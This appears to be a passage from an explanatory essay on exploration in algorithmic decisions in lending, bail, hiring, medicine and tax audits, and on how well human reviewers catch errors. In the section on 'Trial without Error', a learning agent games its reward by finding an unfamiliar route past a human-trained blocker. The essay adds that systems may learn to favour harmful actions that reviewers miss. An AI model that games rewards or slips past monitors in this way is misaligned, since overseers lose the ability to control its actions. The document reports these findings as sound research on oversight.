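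In *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) analysed records from systems that explore less over time. If the exploration rate at decision t is t^(−1/3), it falls to 1% by the millionth decision, and the largest importance weights are then around 100. The bound on the error of a policy learned from T such decisions shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) when the exploration rate stays constant. Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions with fading exploration therefore give about the same error bound as 10,000 with constant exploration. Earlier work had shown that no method of analysis can improve on this rate in the worst case.

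Every guardrail that works by making an action less likely reduces the risk to each person, but also reduces what the system can learn from each month of decisions. Suppose the lender needs 100 exploratory loans to test its estimate for self-employed applicants, and that 200 such applicants apply each month, 160 of whom would repay.

| Propensity of approval | Months needed for 100 loans | Creditworthy applicants refused in that time |
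|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1,520 |
| 1% | 50 | 7,920 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 79,920 |
| 0 | Never reached | 160 a month, indefinitely |

The lender makes the same 100 exploratory loans at any propensity above zero and can expect the same number of defaults. Reducing the propensity from 5% to 0.1% spreads those loans over nearly 42 years, and in that time the lender refuses more than fifty times as many creditworthy people as it would in making the 100 loans at 5%.

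If the exploratory action is a drug that turns out to be inferior, choosing it with a lower probability spreads the same number of trials over a longer period. One advantage of the delay in medicine is that doctors have more time to notice a serious side effect and stop the study. To reduce the harm from the trials themselves, a designer has to explore on people or actions where mistakes are less serious, or answer the question with fewer trials.

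## Human review and the risk it leaves

Technical limits stop only the dangers that a designer has described. A person may notice others, for example from a patient's remark that nobody entered in her file, so many organisations add human review. The system proposes a decision, a reviewer approves, changes or blocks it, and the outcome of the final decision goes back into the system's records. Lee and colleagues count such review among the guardrails on exploration but don't estimate how much risk it leaves.

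A rough estimate needs three numbers. Suppose a system makes N exploratory decisions a year, a share s of them are impermissible, and reviewers miss a share m of those. Then

$$\text{expected impermissible decisions that take effect}=N\times s\times m$$

The lender that decided 2% of its cases at random made 1,000 exploratory decisions a year. If its 600 random refusals are impermissible and its 400 random approvals are acceptable, s is 0.6. Reviewers who catch 90% of the refusals miss 60. To meet the earlier target, a yearly chance below 5% of even one such refusal, they could miss only about 1 in 11,700.

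A second reviewer who also catches 90%, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would cut the 60 to six. Four such reviewers in a row would still leave a 5.8% chance of at least one refusal getting through, so the lender would need five. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because they would all read the same file and see the same recommendation. If 2% of the refusals look convincing to every reviewer, 12 a year will stand however many people check them.

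Much also depends on which decisions a person sees. In the table below, reviewers always catch 90% of the chance refusals that reach them.

| What people review | Chance refusals that reach a reviewer | Caught | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Flagged decisions, if flags cover 70% of chance refusals | 420 | 378 | 222 |
| Appeals, if 10% of refused applicants appeal | 60 | 54 | 546 |

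*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on the use of AI in public services, makes the same point about flags: oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and appointing competent people doesn't settle that. Appeals are an even weaker safeguard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that they rely on people whom a decision has already harmed to ask for a review, and many have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so. Ella would have to suspect that something had gone wrong, and an appeal can't undo a dose that a patient has already taken.

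The lender could flag all 600 refusals by comparing each decision with the model's estimate. But the same software could also reverse them, so nobody would need to review them. Human reviewers are more useful for decisions that such a comparison wouldn't reveal, such as an exploratory loan to someone who mentions on the phone that he is about to lose his job.

### When the misses fall on the same people

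An average miss rate can hide a group that gets much less protection than the rest. Suppose 540 of the 600 refused applicants have ordinary files, and reviewers miss 5% of those refusals. The other 60 have unfamiliar files, such as those with foreign qualifications or income from several small jobs, and reviewers miss 55%. That leaves 27 ordinary applicants and 33 unfamiliar ones without a loan. The average is still 10%, but applicants with unfamiliar files account for more than half of the refusals that stand, though they are only a tenth of those refused.

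The average miss rate also changes if the lender changes how it explores. Thompson sampling explores more on unfamiliar files, so suppose that unfamiliar files now make up 300 of the 600 refusals. Reviewers who are as careful as before would let 15 refusals stand on familiar files and 165 on unfamiliar ones. That is 180 in total, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. A lender that measured the miss rate under one method of exploration can't assume that it holds under another.

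Misses can cluster in time as well. If reviewers catch everything in nine years out of ten and miss everything in the tenth, the average is still 60 misses a year. The chance of at least one miss in a given year falls from near certainty to 10%, but in a year with misses, 600 people lose their loans.

### Why reviewers let decisions through

Psychologists use the term automation bias for excessive deference to a machine. Green distinguishes two forms. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they may follow its advice despite contrary evidence. He reports that the bias also affects experts and persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

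Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this in hiring with 528 participants and 16 occupations. Each participant saw five candidates for a job: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Simulated AI systems with varying degrees of racial bias recommended candidates. Participants showed little bias without recommendations. When they saw recommendations, they picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. A single refusal made by chance is hardly ever obvious, because it forms no pattern.

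Professionals in a larger experiment were far less deferential, but they didn't prevent discrimination either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier test of adding up numbers (for the job) or paying back money (for the loan). Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

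Staff followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded two applicants very differently, staff chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always choosing that applicant. The generic AI still changed the results. Staff who worked alone favoured women, while staff who used the generic AI discriminated against them. Gaudeul and colleagues had warned these staff that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, so a general warning doesn't seem to be enough.

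The 55% figure also shows why frequent disagreement is a poor sign of good review. The exploring lender refuses 40,200 people a year, 600 of them by chance. Reviewers who overturned half of all refusals at random would reverse 300 of those 600, but would also lend to 19,800 people whom the model had turned down for ordinary reasons. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. That rate doesn't give us m, which measures how often they overruled the tool when it was wrong.

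Courts issue default judgments when someone, often a debtor, fails to answer a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that the creditor's papers are in order. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI tool raised reviewers' accuracy on one requirement, the date of the last payment, from 78% to nearly 90%. When the tool was wrong, though, people who used it tended to do slightly worse than people who worked without it. This loss was much smaller than the gain in average accuracy, but it is the relevant figure for exploration, because a chance refusal is a recommendation that is wrong by the model's own estimate.

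Reviewers also catch fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. This suggests that more chance refusals will stand if a loan officer can approve a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it. In the same study, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

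Reviewers also have many files to check. At three minutes a file, 100,000 applications take 5,000 hours, which is about a year's work for three full-time reviewers. Only one file in 167 is a chance refusal, so each reviewer sees about one per working day. In the rest of that day's 160 or so files, the recommendation either follows the model's estimate or is an acceptable exploratory approval.

The reviewer may not know that the system explores at all. A reviewer who sees Ella's file marked "refuse" will probably assume that the machine found a problem, look for it, and settle on her short credit history. Beck and colleagues list four reasons why people accept bad suggestions. One is this habit of expecting logic in a system where there is only chance, and it is the only one of the four for which they devised no test. If the screen showed Ella's estimate of 0.9 and a note that the refusal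 came from a random draw, probably hardly any reviewer would let it stand. But none of these experiments involved a system that explores, so nobody has measured how much such a note would help.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes what can happen when operators lack this kind of information. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found that an automated flight-control system was flawed and that the pilots' training materials included too little information about the system.

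### A person who blocks a machine while it learns

An early test of human review during exploration used video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every move a learning system proposed. If a move would lead to a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the system received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network that had learned to imitate the person's decisions permanently took over the blocking.

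The researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*. Without oversight, the system caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of three games. With oversight, it caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, where the character can die in more varied ways, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not eliminate deaths.

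An earlier version of the *Road Runner* blocker failed after 16 million frames. The character could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the system found another in a corner of the screen that looked unlike anything in the blocker's training data. Deaths then rose almost to the rate seen without oversight. Twenty minutes spent correcting labels in the training data cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

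The miss rate m can rise as a system learns. The system earns nothing from blocked actions, but it may earn a reward when a harmful action gets past the reviewer, and it will then choose that action more often. If a hospital rewarded a system for short stays, the system could come to recommend more of the early discharges that doctors fail to question.

Oversight also had to be permanent. When Saunders and colleagues penalized the system heavily for catastrophes but did not block them, it never stopped causing them. A neural network can forget what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after the system had mastered *Pong*, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move ranged from one in a billion to three in ten.

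They estimated the labour with a simple formula:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In *Pong* the total was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Training a blocker takes more human time when the system is already safer, because catastrophes are rarer. Once the *Pong* system had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had started at that level, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

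The lender's ratio happens to be almost the same as in *Pong*, at one chance refusal in 167 files. At three minutes a file, collecting 120 examples would take about 1,000 hours, or about 100,000 hours if the lender explored a hundred times less often. Lending has one advantage over a video game, because an application can wait until someone has read it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a system could hold back any unfamiliar action until a person has judged it, but add that the rule for spotting unfamiliar actions must never miss a dangerous one.

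Their catastrophes were also easy for a human supervisor to prevent, because the person could see each one coming and stop it at the last moment. A doctor often can't, since a harmful treatment may look reasonable when she approves it.

Later work on learning from human intervention has focused on robots and other moving machines. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related method in which a classifier recognises unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes an effort to learn from fewer interventions. A loan officer cannot see what will happen to a borrower in the way that a robot's supervisor can see the robot heading for a wall.

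### Overrides remove the data

The lender loses no information when a reviewer reverses an exploratory refusal, because refusals produce no repayment records. But when a reviewer blocks an exploratory approval, the lender does not find out whether the borrower would have repaid, which was the reason for proposing the loan. If reviewers block 90% of the 400 chance approvals a year, the lender gets 40 results instead of 400 and needs ten years to learn what it would otherwise have learned in one.

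The remaining results may also be misleading. Suppose the 400 applicants fall into two equal groups that look identical in the system's data. On the phone, a loan officer learns that applicants in the first group have steady customers and those in the second don't. In the first group 75% would repay, and in the second only 45% would. The lender needs 70% to repay to break even. The officer lets through 180 applicants from the first group, of whom 135 repay, and 20 from the second, of whom 9 repay. The records now show 144 repayments from 200 loans, or 72%, so the system learns to lend to everyone of this kind. Although the officer judged nearly every applicant well, the system has learned the wrong policy, because only 60% of all 400 would repay.

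Propensity weighting could correct this in principle. The probability that an exploratory loan really goes ahead is

$$\pi_{\text{final}}=\pi_{\text{system}}\times(1-b)$$

where b is the chance that the reviewer blocks it. If the system proposes a loan with a propensity of 0.05 and reviewers let one in five through, the true propensity is 0.01, and each loan should count a hundred times, not twenty. But here b depends on a phone call that isn't in the records. Unless the officer writes down what she learned, no analyst can work out the right weights.

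Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, studied this kind of difficulty mathematically. In their model, a machine recommends, a person who may have extra information decides, and both see the result. If the two share all their information and know each other's possible policies, they can keep regret over T decisions within

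$$\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}$$

where K is the number of actions and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of policies that the machine and the person are choosing between. With private information, or when neither knows how the other decides, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times √(TN₁), even if the person follows one fixed rule. Suppose the machine considers 20,000 policies instead of 10,000. To guarantee the same average regret, it needs twice as many decisions under the second formula, but only about 7.5% more under the first (with N₂ = 1). The reason is that the machine sees only what the person did with the recommendation it made, and not what she would have done with another.

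This is a worst case, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that learning can be much faster if the person and the machine can learn their parts of the task separately. Their result doesn't justify removing the reviewer, whose private information may be the reason for having one.

Designers also have to decide what the system should learn when a reviewer blocks an action. Saunders and colleagues penalized the system for every blocked action, which is sensible when the action really is catastrophic. If a lender did the same and its officers tended to block loans to immigrants, the system would learn the officers' prejudice and stop proposing those loans. The lender would then never collect the evidence that could have corrected the system.

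A lender can avoid much of this by reviewing exploratory refusals and exploratory approvals differently. Reviewers can freely reverse the refusals, which produce no repayment data. For the approvals, the lender can agree beforehand on a few grounds for blocking, such as a repayment the applicant can't afford, and record which one the reviewer used. A hospital comparing two drugs has no decisions that reviewers can reverse as freely, because either prescription produces data and every override loses some.

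### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the other duties for Annex III systems, these now apply from December 2027.

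Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, although it does require two people to confirm a match, with some exceptions, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It also sets no acceptable miss rate. The requirement that matters most for exploration is that overseers can interpret the output correctly. A reviewer can hardly do that without being told that some recommendations are random, so a developer that hid the exploration would probably be in breach.

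A regulator may struggle to prove that a reviewer deferred too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many tasks the right answer is unstable. Refusals made by chance during exploration are an exception, because the log records both the estimate and the decision that departed from it.

Green doubts that rules of this kind work. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, which an agency can escape by having someone rubber-stamp the results. Others rely on officials' discretion, but American judges have often used theirs to detain defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. He worries most that a reviewer who can't catch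 the errors still makes a bad system look safe, and then takes the blame for it. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works, and get public approval, before they use the system.

Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the machine and add a person to make up for it, without asking how the two will affect each other. Crootof and colleagues argue that the law should regulate the combined system of person and machine. They distinguish the reviewer's role in correcting errors from other roles, such as preserving people's dignity or giving them someone to hold accountable. A reviewer who explains Ella's refusal and listens to her may do some good in those other roles even with a poor record of catching errors.

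### Where review does work

Some evidence is more favourable to human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched for candidates by hand with recruiters who first looked through AI recommendations. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, recruiters' choices from those recommendations scored 0.791, and manual searches without AI scored 0.813. Recruiters who searched manually after looking at the recommendations scored highest. Green himself cites a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and *Man and machine* reports a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm.

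People seem most likely to help when they know something that the machine doesn't. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, calls human judgment in lending indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, which are often the ones where a well-designed lender would explore. Reviewers' working conditions also matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and suffer no career penalty for slowing things down.

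Most of this research does not closely reflect daily practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field for relying largely on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks and on conceptual arguments. A lender that explores could do better with its own records, because it knows which refusals came from a random draw. It could send all 600 to reviewers without marking them, count how many refusals they approve, and reverse the rest before any letter goes out. A year of this would measure a miss rate of 10% to within about two and a half percentage points. It would not be enough to confirm a rate of 1 in 11,700, which would take about 35,000 such refusals without a miss, or 58 years of them.

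## Where exploration has been refused and where it has been allowed

Lee and colleagues expect exploration to be hardest to justify in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. In practice, lenders have approved real applicants at random, and at least one employer has offered interviews that way, but courts have nearly always randomised something other than the decision itself.

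### Bail: randomising what the judge sees

A court that explored would release some people the judge would have held, or hold some the judge would have released, to see what happened. An extra detention keeps an arrestee in jail, and an extra release may do much greater harm to a stranger. Courts have almost never tried either. In one exception, in 1970, California chose some prisoners at random for release six months early. Berecochea and Jaman later found no significant difference between these prisoners and those not chosen in how many returned to prison.

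Researchers who want to test a bail algorithm usually randomise whether the judge sees its output. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal record to score an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge the score and a recommendation only when the number was even. The judge decided every case, and Harvard's ethics board approved the trial.

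The score made little difference to how many people went free. The judge saw the scores of 948 arrestees and granted 705 of them a signature bond, which releases someone on a promise to return. Of the other 943 arrestees, 705 also received one.

It is harder to find out whether the decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed that the lottery gets around this problem of selective labels. Suppose the judge makes an error by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one. The error rate is then

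$$P(\text{bond},\,Y=1)\;-\;P(\text{bond},\,Y=0)\;+\;P(Y_0=0)$$

where Y is 1 if the person commits a new crime and Y₀ is what the person would do on a signature bond. The last term is unknown, but the lottery makes it the same on average with and without the score, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Among the people on signature bonds, 202 committed a new crime and 503 didn't when the judge saw the score, against 211 and 494 when the judge didn't. The difference in error rates is

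$$\frac{202-503}{948}-\frac{211-494}{943}\approx-0.017$$

The score cut errors by 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also found that following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit or harm, but it provided evidence about detention without detaining anyone at random.

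Chance still affected some arrestees indirectly. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, so the last digit of the case number probably changed the decision for at least one person in 18.

A larger trial in Utah had a bigger effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they saw the score and 18.3% when they didn't. Defendants did not know which group they were in. Those in the group without the score were less likely to avoid cash bail, although nobody could have been confident of that beforehand.

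That uncertainty was much smaller in the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s, which Imai and colleagues mention as a forerunner. Project staff interviewed people in custody and identified those they considered safe to release. They then sent judges a random selection of these recommendations and withheld the rest. According to the project's 1963 report, judges released 59% of the people whose recommendations they received and 16% of the others. The staff believed that everyone in the second group deserved to be released, but withheld their recommendations to measure the effect of a recommendation. Withholding those recommendations was much closer to refusing Ella, the loan applicant with an estimate of 0.9, than anything in the modern trials.

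Dozens of American jurisdictions were giving judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2026. The tool doesn't explore. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* that every part of it is a fixed rule. For example, a current violent charge adds three points if the arrestee is 20 or younger, a pending charge adds one, and four points trigger a warning about violence. Everyone with that record gets the warning, so nobody can observe how a judge who saw the score would have treated the same person without the warning.

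They tried to improve the rule anyway by working out every result consistent with the data and choosing the policy whose worst possible result was best. When they gave the harm of a violent crime a low enough weight, judges could safely be warned about fewer people. With a higher weight, the method kept the existing rule. For the overall recommendation between a signature bond and cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change. The county ran no experiment with the rule that could have harmed people, but it also learned little about how to improve the rule.

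### Interviews and interviewers

Exploration in hiring usually takes an hour of an employee's time and gives the applicant an interview. Most of the evidence still comes from records, as in the study by Li and colleagues, whose algorithms were not used to choose real interviewees. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) reports a live experiment. A company trained an algorithm on past applications for technical jobs and used it to pick promising candidates. These candidates were then randomly assigned either to get an interview automatically or to go to a human screener as usual. The algorithm's candidates were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer.

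Candidates randomly assigned to the human screener got the same treatment as all earlier applicants, so nobody was worse off than under the old system, except perhaps people competing for the same posts. Randomly rejecting candidates whom both the algorithm and the screener had approved would have taught the company nothing about those candidates.

Like the bail researchers, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomised a step before the decision. A recruitment firm assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants in the AI group received 12% more job offers. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite, so it was uncertain before the trial which interviewer would serve applicants better.

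### Loans to people a lender would have refused

Credit has the clearest documented cases of exploration on real people. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses records of 59,593 loan applications to Kreditech, an online lender based in Germany. Kreditech granted 1,967 of them (3.3%) without scoring the applicants. The paper reports that these customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted normally.

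Kreditech lost money on defaults, and some borrowers got into debt they couldn't repay. But the company gained a sample of the kind of people who actually apply, on which it could test its scoring model. A lender without such a sample has to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference, and cannot check the guess. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) also uses a sample of randomly approved micro-loans, to compare methods of correcting a model trained only on accepted borrowers. These loans were a one-time benchmark, not part of a system that explored continually.

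*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with a Nigerian company that lends through a phone app and uses data on applicants' phones to decide whom to approve. The trial took in 46,937 new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. For half of them, the company ignored credit scores and approved everyone its fraud checks didn't flag. It applied its usual credit score threshold to the rest. It then gave approved applicants a random limit on their first loan, between about $3 and $36.

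Like the semi-logistic policy, the first part of this trial turned some refusals into approvals and left everyone above the threshold alone. The loans were small but expensive, at 15% to 22% interest a month. In the sample the researchers surveyed, 7% of loans ended in default, and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. A borrower who defaulted could not apply to the company again.

The lender probably lost little. If a repaid loan earns 15% and a defaulted loan loses the whole amount, the lender breaks even when about 87% of loans are repaid, and 93% were. This estimate leaves out running costs and differences in loan size, but it suggests why a company might need little persuasion to run such an experiment.

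After about three months, automatic approval had raised a measure of well-being among applicants below the threshold by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly through lower depression scores. Björkegren and colleagues found no large effect, good or bad, on income, spending or the ability to cope with a crisis. The evidence is weaker than the size of the trial suggests, because the main analysis covers only the 1,618 people who answered a text message and completed a phone survey. Borrowers in trouble with the lender may have been less likely to answer. The researchers weighted the responses to correct for lower participation among automatically approved applicants, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for not taking part.

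A university ethics committee approved the study. The researchers asked for informed consent before the phone survey, months after the lottery, so their participants' consent could not cover the loan decision. The company frequently runs randomised trials as part of its ordinary business, so it needed no special reason to hold the lottery. A lender in the EU would have trouble copying the lottery under the new consumer-credit rules, because half the applicants got approval regardless of their score.

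American mortgage lenders can learn about some refused applicants without lending to them. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows applicants' credit reports after the decision. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan product, such as a credit card, and about half had a car loan. Their record on those debts can stand in for the mortgage they didn't get. The study checked this substitute on approved applicants, who had records for both. However, a person may keep up with a card and fall behind on a mortgage, and the method is of little use for people who, like many of the Nigerian applicants, had never dealt with a formal lender before the app.

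### Newborn babies and the apparently worse treatment

Medicine has allowed exploration far more dangerous than approving a loan at random. The hardest cases concern extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of a baby whose lungs have failed. By the early 1980s, some doctors were convinced that ECMO saved lives. A randomised trial would have to give some babies conventional ventilation instead, which these doctors thought was worse.

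Bartlett and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tried to keep that number low. In their Michigan trial, they chose each baby's treatment by drawing from an urn that began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. If the baby survived, they added a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby died, they added a ball for the other. The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The third baby therefore had a 75% chance of ECMO. That baby and all the later ones received ECMO and survived, and by the tenth baby the chance of drawing conventional treatment had fallen to one in 11.

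Eleven babies received ECMO and all survived, while the one baby who received conventional treatment died. The urn protected the babies in the trial about as well as it could have, but the result was very weak evidence because the comparison depended on a single child, who might have died on either treatment.

A team in Boston therefore ran another trial, which Ware (1989) described in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. It assigned treatments evenly until four babies had died on one of them, and then gave everyone the other. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and one died. If the treatments had been equally good, the chance that all four early deaths would fall in the conventional group was

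$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{19}{4}=\frac{210}{3{,}876}\approx5.4\%$$

Critics, including the statisticians Donald Berry and Richard Royall, argued that the Michigan results and earlier experience had already made the conventional arm indefensible. They also objected to the consent process. The team asked only the parents of babies assigned to ECMO, and the other parents did not learn that their child was in an experiment.

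The best argument for the Boston team is the death rate in its control group. Past records had suggested that around 80% of such babies would die on conventional treatment, but only 40% did. Doctors who relied on those records would have overestimated the advantage of ECMO, and reasonable colleagues could still doubt that it was better. This is a defense of the random assignment, but not of leaving half the parents uninformed.

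The doubts lasted until a British trial of 185 babies, published in 1996. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. If the conventional-care group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more babies would have lived. The urn in Michigan had assigned only one baby to conventional care, which turned out to be the worse treatment, but its results persuaded so few people that later trials gave conventional care to a hundred more.

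### Sepsis doses learned from records

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has attracted more reinforcement-learning research than almost any other illness, but researchers have not let their algorithms learn by treating patients. The best-known system is the *Artificial Intelligence Clinician* of Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018). It learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs to give every four hours. The researchers then tested it on records from other hospitals, where mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the system would have chosen.

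Nobody explored on these patients, and the records contain little evidence about the system's full course of treatment, which lasts up to 72 hours and involves up to 18 choices. If doctors agree with the system half the time at each step, the chance that they follow it through all 18 is 0.5¹⁸, or one in 262,144, so the records probably contain no such patient. With 80% agreement, there would be about 300. An analyst can combine partial matches and adjust for how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, but the result depends heavily on a few patients. Doctors also tend to give the largest doses to the sickest people, so patients who received smaller doses may have survived because they were less sick.

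Sepsis seems to meet the condition of real uncertainty as well as ECMO did, since doctors disagree about fluids and drugs. Trials with ethics approval compare fixed treatment plans for it. An algorithm that changed doses at random every four hours would be harder to defend, because a patient might receive a sequence of treatments that no doctor had ever proposed.

### A toothbrush that asks at random

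Learning systems already explore routinely in mobile health, where the action is usually a message. Gazi and colleagues cite five clinical trials from 2024 and 2025 in which reinforcement learning showed promise for deciding when to offer people support. One of them tested Oralytics, a programme for dental patients that Trella and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*.

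Oralytics decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each participant a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. An electronic toothbrush measured how well they brushed. The trial ran from autumn 2023 to summer 2024 with 79 people who had agreed to take part. The algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling that pooled everyone's data and updated regularly. Its designers kept the probability of a message between 0.2 and 0.8 at every decision.

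These bounds are there for later analysis, not to protect participants. They ensure that no recorded decision has to count more than five times when analysts estimate what another policy would have achieved. They also keep the system exploring even when its estimates clearly favor one choice. Over 140 decisions, someone for whom messages are useless can expect to receive at least 28, and someone who needs every message can expect to miss at least that many. A lender using the same bounds would refuse a fifth of its best applicants. Here the harm is limited to annoying messages or poorly brushed teeth, and participants can leave.

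The most likely harm is that people stop using the app. Gazi and colleagues warn that poorly delivered messages may lead someone to remove it, which ends both the help that person gets and the system's learning from them. The designers therefore have their own reason to limit bad exploration. A court or a tax office lacks that incentive because the people it deals with can't opt out.

### Tax audits, border tests and rides to court

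The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explores without anyone's permission, by auditing some returns at random as well as those that look suspicious. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report about 15,000 random audits a year, a number that was already falling. That is roughly one individual return in 10,000. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, and critics have complained for years about the burden on honest taxpayers.

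The agency justifies the random audits by its legal duty to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, a gap that stood at $441 billion. The random audits also supply the data for the risk model that selects many of the ordinary audits. A model trained only on suspicious returns would have the same problem as the greedy lender, because nobody would discover a new kind of evasion among people the model rated low-risk.

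The study asked whether a single bandit algorithm could replace the two separate kinds of audit. Its main proposal gives each return a weight

$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\hat r-\kappa)}}$$

where r̂ is the extra tax the model expects to find and κ is the amount at which a purely greedy agency would stop auditing. The number α sets how much the agency explores. For a return one unit below the cut-off, the weight is 0.475 when α is 0.1, almost as high as the 0.525 for a return one unit above it. When α is 5, the weight below the cut-off drops to 0.007. The algorithm groups returns with similar weights, picks a group with a probability that depends on its average weight, and audits a random member. Because every audit has a known propensity, the agency can correct for it and estimate unpaid tax without bias.

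On audit records from 2006 to 2014, greedy selection raised plenty of revenue but badly misjudged total unpaid tax. Making a small share of audits random removed most of that error. Optimistic selection, which favours returns the model is unsure about, raised no more money. It audited more high earners because the model's errors were larger for them, so they bore more of the exploration.

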